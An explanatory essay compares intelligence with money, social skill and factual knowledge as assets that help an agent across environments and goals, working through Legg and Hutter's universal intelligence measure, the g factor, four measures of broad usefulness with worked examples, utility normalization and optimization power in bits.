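# Is intelligence more broadly useful than wealth? Comparing what helps an agent across environments and goals

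## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals, but so do money, physical strength, good connections and specific knowledge such as bus times. Intelligence may seem the most widely useful of these, helping an agent in any environment and with any goal. To assess that claim, we first have to settle what the word "intelligence" covers, and a well-known definition shows how hard this is.

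The definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They wanted one measure for people, animals and machines, so they gathered experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarized what these had in common in a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then formalized it mathematically. But people also use the sentence without the mathematics, and on its own it has problems.

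In about 2020, the LessWrong user MichaelA pointed out in *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* that a gift of a billion dollars would also fit the one-sentence definition. The money would help him achieve far more of his goals in many environments, yet nobody would say it had made him cleverer. He anticipated the reply that money can buy intelligence, through courses or through early retirement and years of study. It can, but most of what a billion dollars does for its owner doesn't depend on making him more intelligent. Strength, attractiveness, charisma and powerful friends raise the same difficulty. MichaelA allowed that intelligence might help in a wider range of environments than any of these. He thought a billion dollars would have been useless before about 1700, but would have helped anyone, in any country, with most goals between 1900 and 2020. This is too generous,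 since a private dollar fortune would have endangered its owner in Stalin's Soviet Union. A commenter replied that the formal version of the definition excludes money because money belongs to the state of the world and not to the agent. MichaelA answered that the sentence on its own doesn't have this restriction.

### A traveller in an unknown town

A woman steps off a train at ten in the evening in a town she has never seen, and she needs a bed. She is the *agent*, which means anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The *environment* is everything she interacts with, including streets, hotels, prices and other people. Describing it means describing how it responds to her actions, such as whether anyone answers when she rings a certain doorbell. Her *goal* is a rule that scores how good each outcome is for her, such as 1 for a bed by midnight and 0 for a bench in the station.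 Computer scientists call such a rule a reward function. Her *state* is her situation at a given moment, including what she owns, so at ten o'clock it includes being on the platform and having 40 euros in her purse. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing actions based on what she has observed so far.

Suppose the hotel by the station charges 90 euros and a guesthouse across the river charges 35. Her policy is to try the nearest hotel and, if she cannot pay, to go back to the bench. With 40 euros, this policy scores 0. With another 60 euros, the same policy scores 1. If she has only the original 40 euros but a better policy, which is to look further afield before giving up, she finds the guesthouse and also scores 1. Extra money changes her state and better thinking changes her policy, but in both cases the *gain*, the difference between her score with the help and her score without it, is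 1.

An *asset* is anything that may help an agent in this way. Four assets matter most for the comparison, and the traveller could use any of them tonight. Intelligence would let her work out from an unfamiliar street map that cheaper rooms probably lie away from the station. Money would pay for the expensive hotel. With social skill, she may get the ticket clerk talking until he remembers a cousin with a spare room. She may also know a particular fact, that the guesthouse across the river charges 35 euros. The fact solves her problem faster than intelligence could, but it is useless in the next town. It is less obvious how useful the other three assets would be elsewhere.

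### Two meanings of one word

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that people confuse two meanings of "intelligence". One is a set of mental abilities such as reasoning, memory and learning, and the other is whatever makes an agent achieve its goals. *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) argues that thinking clearly about the future of artificial intelligence requires being clear about what the word means. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), Vinding applied the distinction to a remark that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. He replied that a clever head without arms or legs would not escape from a lion. Humans keep clear of lions thanks to an upright walk, hands with fine control, vocal cords, a brain that can take in a culture, and everything that generations of people have built with these.

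One may object that other animals have useful limbs too, and that tools benefit whoever is smart enough to use them. Vinding's interlocutors stressed this, and one wrote that the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of the tool-shaped parts of the world. Vinding accepts that the brain is necessary but denies that it is sufficient for more than a few of our purposes. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since an asset can be indispensable for nearly everything, as oxygen is, and still explain little of why one person achieves more than another.

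A person can also be intelligent in the ordinary sense without being good at achieving goals. A commenter on the LessWrong post *disentangling competence and intelligence* gives the example of someone with a weak will, who may be highly intelligent and still fail to do what would serve his own ends. The goal-achieving meaning can even apply to companies. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who called the chip maker Intel a superintelligence, which Vinding defines as "a super goal achiever". Intel qualifies because its large teams of people and computers design better chips, which then go into better computers for the next round of design. Under this definition, the company's factories and money are as much a part of its intelligence as its engineers' brains are.

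This matters a great deal for the claim that intelligence is the most widely useful asset. Under the goal-achieving meaning, anything that adds to an agent's ability to achieve goals is part of intelligence by definition. That includes money, and it would include any newly discovered asset that helps in more places than clear thinking does. The claim then compares a bundle of assets with one of its parts, so hardly any discovery could refute it. It is not strictly a truth of logic, because an extra asset can occasionally do harm, as when a fortune attracts kidnappers, and the bundle then does worse somewhere than one of its parts would have done alone.

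If intelligence means mental ability, the claim can be tested. A psychologist can measure how well people reason and remember without asking whether they get what they want from life, and then check whether the better reasoners succeed more often. They might do better at nearly everything, or only at school and in laboratories, with richer but less able people doing better elsewhere. Vinding bets that the size of the world economy is a far better measure than IQ of what a randomly chosen person can achieve, but he gives no data for this. The comparison is also uneven, because world output is the same for everyone alive in a given year. It may help explain why people today can do more than people in 1800, but not why one person can do more than another living at the same time. Still, his bet suggests what would count against the claim, namely evidence that wealth predicts what people can achieve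 better than IQ does.

The evidence that intelligence is broadly useful is not fully independent of how intelligence tests are made. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019) criticizes researchers for checking the tests against school grades, job ratings and similar marks of success, which they chose largely because these are easy to measure and Western societies prize them. If test makers keep the questions that predict grades, it is unsurprising that the tests predict grades. Test scores that predict success at goals not used to design the tests are better evidence that intelligence is broadly useful.

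Several writers have tried to define intelligence in terms of goals while still excluding wealth. According to Matuschak's notes *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence as a field, defined intelligence as only "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper that seeks common terms for psychology and computer science, restricts human intelligence to completing novel goals through perception and cognition. These definitions work as long as one can tell which part of an achievement is computational. MichaelA suggested a different test, which is that intelligence helps an agent both choose plans that suit its values and carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. For example, doubling a philanthropist's budget increases the damage if her plan is counterproductive,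 while better judgement might lead her to drop the plan.

*What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, calls the ability in Legg and Hutter's sentence "optimization power" and proposes defining intelligence as that power divided by the resources used. If two travellers both find a bed, the one who spent 35 euros scores higher than the one who spent 90. This handles the case of the billionaire well enough, but an agent that achieves almost nothing can still score well if it uses few enough resources. MIRI itself describes the definition as imprecise.

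The useful notion for a comparison with money is *general intelligence*, the ability to choose actions well in situations that nobody specified in advance. This is a mental ability that doesn't include the traveller's money, so asking how much it helps her isn't circular.

### General intelligence and the g factor

Psychologists use a very similar phrase for something else. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The LessWrong reference page *general intelligence* gives one of his figures: pupils' marks in French and in English had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no linear connection and 1 a perfect one. Spearman explained such figures by a common factor, now known as *g*. In the simplest version of his model, each pupil's mark in a subject is the sum of two parts:

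mark = (loading × *g*) + a part specific to the subject

The loading measures how strongly the subject depends on *g*. If all marks and *g* are on the same standard scale, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another, then the correlation between two subjects equals the product of their loadings. If French and English, which correlate at 0.67, have the same loading, it must be about 0.82, because 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67. So *g* correlates more closely with either subject (0.82) than the subjects do with each other (0.67), which is the pattern that Spearman reported across many tests. Showing that the two loadings are in fact equal would require correlations among more than two subjects.

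Later psychologists built on this, and many now accept a model that Sternberg describes as a three-level hierarchy, with *g* at the top and narrower abilities such as inductive reasoning, spatial visualisation and memory below it.

The *g* factor thus describes how differences in people's abilities correlate. If everyone in a population had exactly the same abilities, their marks would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no *g*, even if they were all very good at finding a bed in a strange town. *g* also need not be a single thing in the head. Vinding compares it to a country's gross domestic product, one informative number that sums up many separate activities. Abilities that correlate in people need not correlate in other kinds of agent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, discuss the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of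 "savant" systems, which far exceed human beings in a few applications and fall far below them in others.

The usual score, IQ, has a related limitation. As Legg and Hutter stress, it always places a person relative to a group. Testers set the group's average at 100 and, in the United States, commonly set the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) at 15. An IQ therefore can't be doubled in the same sense as a sum of money. Anyone who compares intelligence with a billion dollars has to say how much intelligence they mean. A billion dollars is an extraordinary fortune, so comparing it with a slightly better than average mind would favor wealth from the start.

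In the 1960s, the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished *fluid* from *crystallised* ability. Fluid ability is the power to learn new skills and deal with new situations, while crystallised ability is the power to accumulate and recall knowledge. Standard tests measure both. The current Stanford-Binet intelligence test, for example, has separate parts for fluid reasoning and knowledge. John Raven's progressive matrices mainly measure fluid ability. The person taking the test sees, say, a circle in a box, then a circle with a cross in it, then a circle with a triangle in it, and picks the figure that best continues the series. Because solving these puzzles requires finding abstract patterns and hardly any knowledge, psychologists count them among the tests that depend most heavily on *g*.

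The distinction matters for an example Sternberg uses to argue that the skills in IQ tests are not the fundamental ones. He and his colleagues found that Yup'ik children in Alaska could drive a dog sled from one fishing village to another in winter, across scores of miles of tundra without obvious landmarks. He writes that most of their teachers would die in the attempt. But the children grew up there, so the example does not separate their reasoning ability from what they had learned about snow, dogs and distances, and their advantage might disappear in a desert.

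If all such knowledge counts as intelligence, then intelligence includes things with very narrow uses, such as the dates of the American presidents (MichaelA's example), and it can hardly be true that every part of it is more widely useful than money. It is cleaner to count knowledge of particular facts as a separate asset, though the line between that knowledge and intelligence will not be sharp. Knowing how to read maps is also knowledge, but it helps a traveller in every town that has a map.

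## Four ways to measure how widely something is useful

An asset might count as widely useful if it helps more than its rivals in every situation, helps in most situations, helps a lot on average, or always helps at least a little. Intelligence may rank higher in one of these senses and money in another, so each sense should have its own formula.

All four formulas use an asset's gain, which can differ for every pair of an environment and a goal, such as a strange town and the goal of finding a bed there. If *p* stands for such a pair, then

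gain(A, *p*) = score in *p* with asset A − score in *p* without A

The gain from an asset depends on who receives it, so a comparison has to start from a particular agent. The extra 60 euros that got the traveller a hotel room would not have helped someone who already had 200 euros. The post *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests judging agents against a fixed reference agent, which could be one that does nothing. For comparing assets, the natural reference is the same person without the asset. If she were compared with an agent that does nothing, she would also get credit for everything she could do without the asset.

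### The four measures

*Dominance* is the strictest of the four. Asset A dominates asset B if

gain(A, *p*) ≥ gain(B, *p*) for every pair *p*, and gain(A, *p*) > gain(B, *p*) for at least one

Dominance requires no decision about which situations matter most. It is also conclusive, because an asset that dominates another does at least as well on the other three measures. But it seldom gives an answer, because a single situation in which money helps less prevents it from dominating, no matter how often or how much it helps more in others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing something about its goals. Alexander Turner and his co-authors get more answers by asking what is better for most goals instead of all of them.

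The other measures may use weights. Let *w*(*p*) be the weight of pair *p*, with all the weights adding up to 1. *Coverage* is the share of pairs in which the gain passes a threshold *t*:

coverage(A, *t*) = sum of *w*(*p*) over the pairs where gain(A, *p*) > *t*

If all pairs have the same weight, this is the fraction of pairs that pass. Planners use a similar measure when they must choose something like a flood defence without knowing the future climate. *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* calls it the domain criterion, the fraction of scenarios in which a plan performs well enough. MichaelA seems to have had coverage in mind in the comments on *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, where he called the range of environments in his billion-dollar example wide, though not maximally wide. Coverage doesn't measure how far a gain exceeds the threshold, so with a threshold of zero,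 an asset that always helps slightly gets a perfect score.

The *weighted average gain* does take size into account:

average(A) = sum of *w*(*p*) × gain(A, *p*) over all pairs

An average does not measure how the gains are spread across situations. An asset that helps enormously in one situation and nowhere else can have the same average as one that helps a little everywhere, but only the second is broadly useful in any ordinary sense.

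The *worst-case gain* is the smallest gain in any pair:

worst(A) = minimum of gain(A, *p*) over all pairs

The worst-case measure depends on a single pair of environment and goal, however rare or odd, and a long enough list of environments makes it useless. If the list includes a sealed cell where nothing the prisoner does affects the outcome, every asset adds 0 there, so no asset can have a worst case above 0.

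### An example with four environments

Suppose the traveller may face any of four situations: finding a bed in a city, getting her broken-down car repaired in a village, passing an exam, or getting rescued from an uninhabited island. The situations have equal weight, and her score in each is her probability of success. She can have either a modest improvement in her reasoning ability or 1,000 euros. The gains below are invented.

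| | Ability | 1,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the city | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gain in the village | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gain in the exam | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gain on the island | 0.1 | 0 |
| Coverage above 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Coverage above 0.2 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average gain | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Worst-case gain | 0.1 | 0 |

Neither asset dominates, since money helps more in the city and the village and ability helps more in the exam and on the island. Ability scores higher on coverage above zero and on the worst case, while money scores higher on the average and on coverage above 0.2. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the first four rows and still disagree about whether intelligence is more widely useful than money.

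Plotting coverage against the threshold shows how coverage relates to the average gain. Ability's curve stays at 100% until the threshold reaches 0.1 and then falls to zero. Money's curve starts at 50%, drops to 25% at 0.3, and falls to zero at 0.6. When no gain is negative, the area under the curve equals the average gain. For ability this is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and for money it is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.225. Money helps in fewer places, but its gains there are large enough to give it the higher average.

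The average also depends on the weights. If the exam and the island have a weight of 0.45 each, and the city and the village 0.05 each, money's average falls to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.045, below ability's average, which is still 0.1. If the city and the village have equal weights, money has the higher average only when their combined weight is more than about 22% of the total. Whenever each of two assets gains more than the other in some situation, one can give either the higher average by putting nearly all the weight on a situation that suits it. A claim about average usefulness therefore needs a reason for its weights, such as how often people meet each situation or, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, how simple the environment is.

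Being cautious doesn't settle the choice either. A cautious person might compare the worst-case gains and choose ability. But she might instead follow a rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage and minimize her largest possible *regret*, the difference between what her choice gains and what the better choice would have gained. If she chooses ability and ends up in the city, her regret is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If she chooses money, her regret is at most 0.1, in the exam or on the island, so by this rule she would take the money.

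Environmental planners face the same disagreement between measures. In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues broke such measures down into three choices: whether to use raw performance, regret or a pass mark; which scenarios to include; and how to combine the results into one number. They used Adelaide's water supply, the management of Lake Como and flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on the Rhine to test their account of when measures agree. In their view, the right measure depends partly on how risk-averse the decision-maker is. This makes sense for a planner who must choose one option, but it is less helpful for someone asking which asset is more widely useful, since the answer should not depend on that person's attitude to risk.

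### A real case from video games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) tested five learning methods on 55 games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. In 40 of the games, learning programs beat simple baseline players, which pressed buttons at random or pressed mostly the same one. Learning therefore had a coverage of 40 out of 55, but it did not dominate. In *Tennis*, for example, a player that did nothing came out best, because not playing meant it never lost a point.

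To compare methods across games, Bellemare and colleagues put each game's scores on a scale where the worst baseline player got 0 and the best got 1. A method called LSH had by far the highest average, but they found that this lead came entirely from one game, *Zaxxon*, in which LSH scored 3,365 points and the best baseline player scored 2. LSH's score in that game is nearly 1,700 on the common scale, which adds about 30 to its average over 55 games. LSH did significantly better than another method, BASS, in 17 games and significantly worse in 36. Like money in the example above, LSH has a higher average that comes from fewer places.

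One remedy is to use the median, the middle score, but it can miss widespread failure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) points out that scores of zero on nearly half the tasks do not affect the median. An asset that was worthless in 49 of 100 situations could therefore have the same median as one that helped in all of them. Some researchers instead average the middle half of the scores, as *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) does for 26 Atari games, but this also discards the lowest quarter, where an asset's failures would be. That paper also plots coverage at every threshold. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such curves because they show whether a program is broadly competent or excels at only a few tasks. The whole curve is likewise more informative than any single number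 for comparing money with intelligence.

### Putting different goals on one scale

The four-environment example scored every goal as a probability of success, which made gains comparable across goals. Many goals come in degrees, however, and it is unclear how a better bed compares with a higher exam mark. Economists represent a person's preferences by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. If *u* is such a function, then *a* × *u* + *b* represents the same preferences for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Adding *b* does not change gains, because it cancels when one subtracts one score from another, but multiplying by *a* scales every gain for that goal by *a*.

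Suppose we score the exam and the island out of 10 instead of 1. Ability's gains there become 1 each, and its average rises to 0.55. Money's average stays at 0.225 because its gains there are zero. Ability now has the higher average, though only the units have changed. Multiplying a goal's scores by ten has the same effect on the comparison as multiplying its weight by ten, so weights mean little until the units are fixed.

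Several methods put utility functions on a common scale. The philosophical paper *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* examines them for the problem of weighing different people's preferences, or different moral theories, against one another. The simplest sets each goal's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, which means dividing every gain by the range:

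scaled gain = gain ÷ (best utility − worst utility)

Other methods divide by the distance from the average to the best outcome, by the distance from the worst outcome to the average, or by the standard deviation of the outcomes.

Dividing gains by the distance from the average outcome to the best gives more weight to avoiding a rare disaster than to achieving a rare success, even when the two goals are mirror images of each other. When someone crosses a road, nearly all outcomes are fine and a few are terrible, so the average is close to the best and the gains are divided by a small number. When someone prospects for gold, nearly all outcomes are poor and a few are excellent, so the average is far below the best and the gains are divided by a large number. Dividing by the distance from the worst outcome to the average has the opposite bias.

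Dividing by the range avoids this but exaggerates goals that have only two levels. Suppose half the outcomes of a pass-or-fail goal are worth 0 and half are worth 1, so passing is a step of the full range. Suppose another goal has 100 outcomes, of which one is worth 0, one is worth 100, 49 are worth 49 and 49 are worth 51. For nearly everyone with this second goal, getting from 49 to 51 is the improvement that matters in practice, but it is only 0.02 of the range, so passing counts 50 times as much. If we divide by the standard deviation, the two steps become 2 and about 0.28, and passing counts only about seven times as much. The paper tentatively favours this last method, though it requires a judgement about how likely or common each outcome is, which is another set of weights.

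Another choice is whether to set the scale separately in each situation. If the traveller's worst possible night in a rich town is in a plain hotel room and her best is in a suite, separate scales make that difference as large as the one between a freezing doorway and a bed elsewhere. *Statistical normalization methods* argues against separate scales partly because they prevent any situation from having higher stakes than another. A single scale avoids this problem but is harder to apply, because it requires knowing how good the outcomes are in every situation.

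Game researchers commonly score agents on a scale where random play is 0 and average human play is 1, which makes the scores easy to interpret. But Bellemare and colleagues warned that people often don't play for the highest score, and that they bring knowledge from outside the game.

Dominance and coverage above zero don't depend on the units used to score each goal, because multiplying a goal's scores by a positive number cannot turn a loss into a gain or change which of two assets produces the larger gain. In the example, ability helps in four situations and money in two, whatever units we choose. The average, the size of the worst-case gain and coverage above thresholds such as 0.2 all depend on the units.

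### Counting rare outcomes in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed avoiding utilities altogether in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure only requires a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. One counts how many outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and compares this with the number of all possible outcomes:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

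The result is in *bits*, and each extra bit means half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one the agent reached. Suppose the traveller could end up in any of 64 places tonight. The station bench is the worst, so all 64 are at least as good, which gives log₂ (64 ÷ 64) = 0 bits. If money gets her the fourth-best bed, she achieves log₂ (64 ÷ 4) = 4 bits, 4 more than on the bench. Multiplying her utilities by ten would not change these results.

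Money counts fully on this measure. The economist Robin Hanson commented that it was not yet clear what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so gains more optimization power than Einstein. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits. Counting money is not a defect when comparing assets, because the point is to measure money and ability by the same standard.

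The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in the comments. Suppose that a program must output 10 million binary digits. In one task, all the digits must be the same, so only 2 of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs are correct, which makes the task worth 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more outputs meet this requirement, so the task is worth fewer bits. Yet writing a good song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

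Yudkowsky answered that the all-the-same task seems easy only because people see the shortcut at once. A mind that could only try random outputs, and learned only whether each was right or wrong, would find the song sooner. He concluded that our sense of how impressive a solution is must be built from the simpler notion of optimization. The exchange continued on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where a later commenter replied that the all-the-same task would again be much easier if the program learned how close each attempt came. Ord's example shows that bits are a poor measure of difficulty. But an asset's gain concerns what the agent achieves, not how hard it was to achieve, so the objection is weaker here than it is against bits as a measure of intelligence.

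A more important limitation for the comparison with money is that bits don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of three outcomes. This scores log₂ (3 ÷ 2), or about 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post tries to fix this by measuring what fraction of the utility above the worst outcome comes from results at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary, dreadful outcome with zero probability could then push the agent's score arbitrarily close to zero. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

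Bits also don't make different goals comparable. An agent that only wants a coin not to land heads can achieve about 1 bit, however much it cares about the coin, while Ord's digits offer almost 10 million, so the digits would dominate an average over goals. Counting all outcomes equally is also unrealistic, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the probability of doing at least as well by default, without the agent's action. One commenter objected that finding this default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, for example, so measuring what the agent contributed requires knowing how easy the goal was to begin with.

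### How much money against how much ability?

Even with a perfect scale for goals, the comparison depends on the amount of each asset. The example compared a modest improvement in reasoning with 1,000 euros, but nothing makes these amounts equivalent. Suppose that the gain from money is proportional to the sum, up to 1,000 euros. With 400 euros, the traveller gains 0.24 in the city and 0.12 in the village, and money's average gain is 0.09. Ability's average gain of 0.1 is now higher, even with equal weights. The two averages are equal at about 444 euros.

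The exchange rate between money and ability, meaning the sum that gains as much as the improvement in ability, depends on the environment and on what the agent already has. In the city, 1,000 euros gain 0.6, so about 167 euros match the improvement. In the village, it takes about 333 euros. In the exam and on the island, no sum is enough, so there is no exchange rate.

Hanson suggested treating the question as economists treat production, with a function that describes how output on a particular task depends on the inputs. If *v* is the score, *x* the amount of ability and *m* the amount of money, the rate at which money replaces ability in one environment is

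(∂*v*/∂*x*) ÷ (∂*v*/∂*m*)

that is, the extra score from a little more ability divided by the extra score from one more euro. This makes the rate precise for each task, but doesn't say how to combine the rates of different tasks into one.

Economists often compare unlike things by their market prices. Yudkowsky objected in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that this lets hedge funds set the values, so a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. He added that the market value of IQ reflects only differences between humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. Also, a wage shows what an employer will pay for someone's ability, which may have little to do with how much that ability helps them pass an exam or survive on an island.

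A more practical approach is to compare equally rare amounts of each. For example, one could compare having an IQ of about 115, which is higher than that of 84% of the population, with being richer than 84% of the population. This avoids comparing a billionaire with someone slightly brighter than average. But the answer then depends on the population, since being richer than 84% of people takes much more wealth in a rich country than in a poor one.

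Some conclusions, however, don't depend on the amounts chosen. In the example, the improvement in ability dominates any sum up to about 167 euros, because it then helps at least as much in the city and more in the exam and on the island. No sum dominates the improvement in ability, because money is useless on the island. This asymmetry holds at any exchange rate between money and ability, provided there are places where money is useless and ability is not.

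## Legg and Hutter's definition, and why money drops out of it

Legg and Hutter define intelligence mathematically as a weighted sum of an agent's scores across infinitely many environments. A billion dollars cannot raise that sum because of how they separate the agent from its environment.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and the agent responds with an action *a*. This produces a history:

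o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent, written π, is a policy, which is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter put no limits on how π works inside, so it could be a computer program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

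The agent also learns its goal from the rewards. People can explain goals to each other in words, but a trainer teaches a dog by giving it a treat when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that a machine understands instructions either. Every agent then has the same narrow goal of collecting reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore two different environments. Each μ corresponds to what we earlier called an environment-goal pair.

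Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification. Strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when a hot stove causes pain. They think a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment would be more accurate. But they would not give the agent control over its own rewards, because a perfect agent could then always give itself the maximum.

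Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the coins on the table are the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. Suppose instead that each coin lands heads with probability 0.8. Two heads now come up in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of rounds, and exactly one head in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A player who keeps count will eventually switch from guessing one to guessing two, and win twice as often. The dollars are a score and not wealth, since the player can't spend them on anything that would improve later guesses.

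### One number for each environment

Rewards arrive at different times, so Legg and Hutter needed a way to combine them. They compare two agents. The first quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per round. The second explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but the second pulls ahead after 640 rounds. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

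Researchers often handle this by discounting, which means multiplying the reward in round *i* by γ^*i*, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, the agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. But for any fixed γ, some task requires planning further ahead than that, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition instead of one for each γ. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then simply

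V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

The Two Coins Game as described above breaks this rule because it can go on paying a dollar forever. It follows the rule if the prize shrinks from 1/2 in the first round to 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, since these prizes add up to 1. With fair coins, always guessing one head then has a value of 1/2, and always guessing no heads has a value of 1/4. Guessing at random has a value of 1/3 whatever the bias, because exactly one of the three possible guesses is right each time.

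### The list of environments and the weights

Legg and Hutter wanted to include as many environments as possible. They had to leave out those with no finite description, because no computer could use them to test an agent. Their set E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. These environments can involve chance, because a short program can specify that heads and tails each have a probability of one half, even though no program can generate truly random coin tosses.

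Since E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simple explanations. Legg and Hutter want their measure to do the same on average, even if the simple explanation is sometimes wrong.

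They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. A long random string has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Each additional bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth.

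The *universal intelligence* of agent π is the sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all environments μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| π | The agent, meaning its rule for choosing actions |
| μ | An environment, including the goal that its rewards define |
| E | All computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1 |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, in bits |
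| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect in μ |

The reference machine accepts only programs that are not the beginning of another valid program, which keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1. An agent's score therefore lies between 0 and 1. Improving an agent's policy from π to π′ raises its score by Υ(π′) − Υ(π), the weighted sum of the gains in each environment. This is essentially the weighted average gain from the four-environment example, extended to infinitely many environments. The weights are open to dispute, and Legg (2007) remarked in an online comment that a measure for human-sized things on Earth would need to be adjusted.

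Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every object. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated environments, but they present the formula as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test.

### From random play to AIXI

To check that the formula gives sensible results, Legg and Hutter considered a series of agents. The lowest-scoring agent, apart from those that try to do badly, acts completely at random and does well only where almost any behavior earns rewards.

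Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, also scores very low. Its value in chess is high, but chess is only one environment, and describing its rules takes a fairly long program. If that program needs 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1,000) to Υ, a number with 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. An agent that got a value of only 0.1 in a guessing game with a 20-bit program would add far more, about one ten-millionth. Legg and Hutter note that Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

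A basic learner does better. It records the rewards that followed each action after each observation. In 90% of rounds, it takes the action with the best record, and in the rest it acts at random. It plays chess badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

It cannot exploit all of them, though. In one environment, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. There is nothing to observe, and the basic learner's table has no column for its own previous action. It therefore can't learn to alternate, but an agent that records the last two rounds can. Deep Blue might do worse than random play, since a machine that always made the same move would earn nothing, while a random agent would get about half of the available reward.

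Another environment requires looking ahead. The agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide and can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides back down in the next round and gets a larger reward. In round *k*, resting gives a reward of 2^(−*k*−4) and sliding gives 2^(−*k*). Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting twice, so an agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, while one that considers only the next reward will rest.

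AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ by construction. It considers every environment consistent with its history, weights them by simplicity, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because it relies on K, which is uncomputable.

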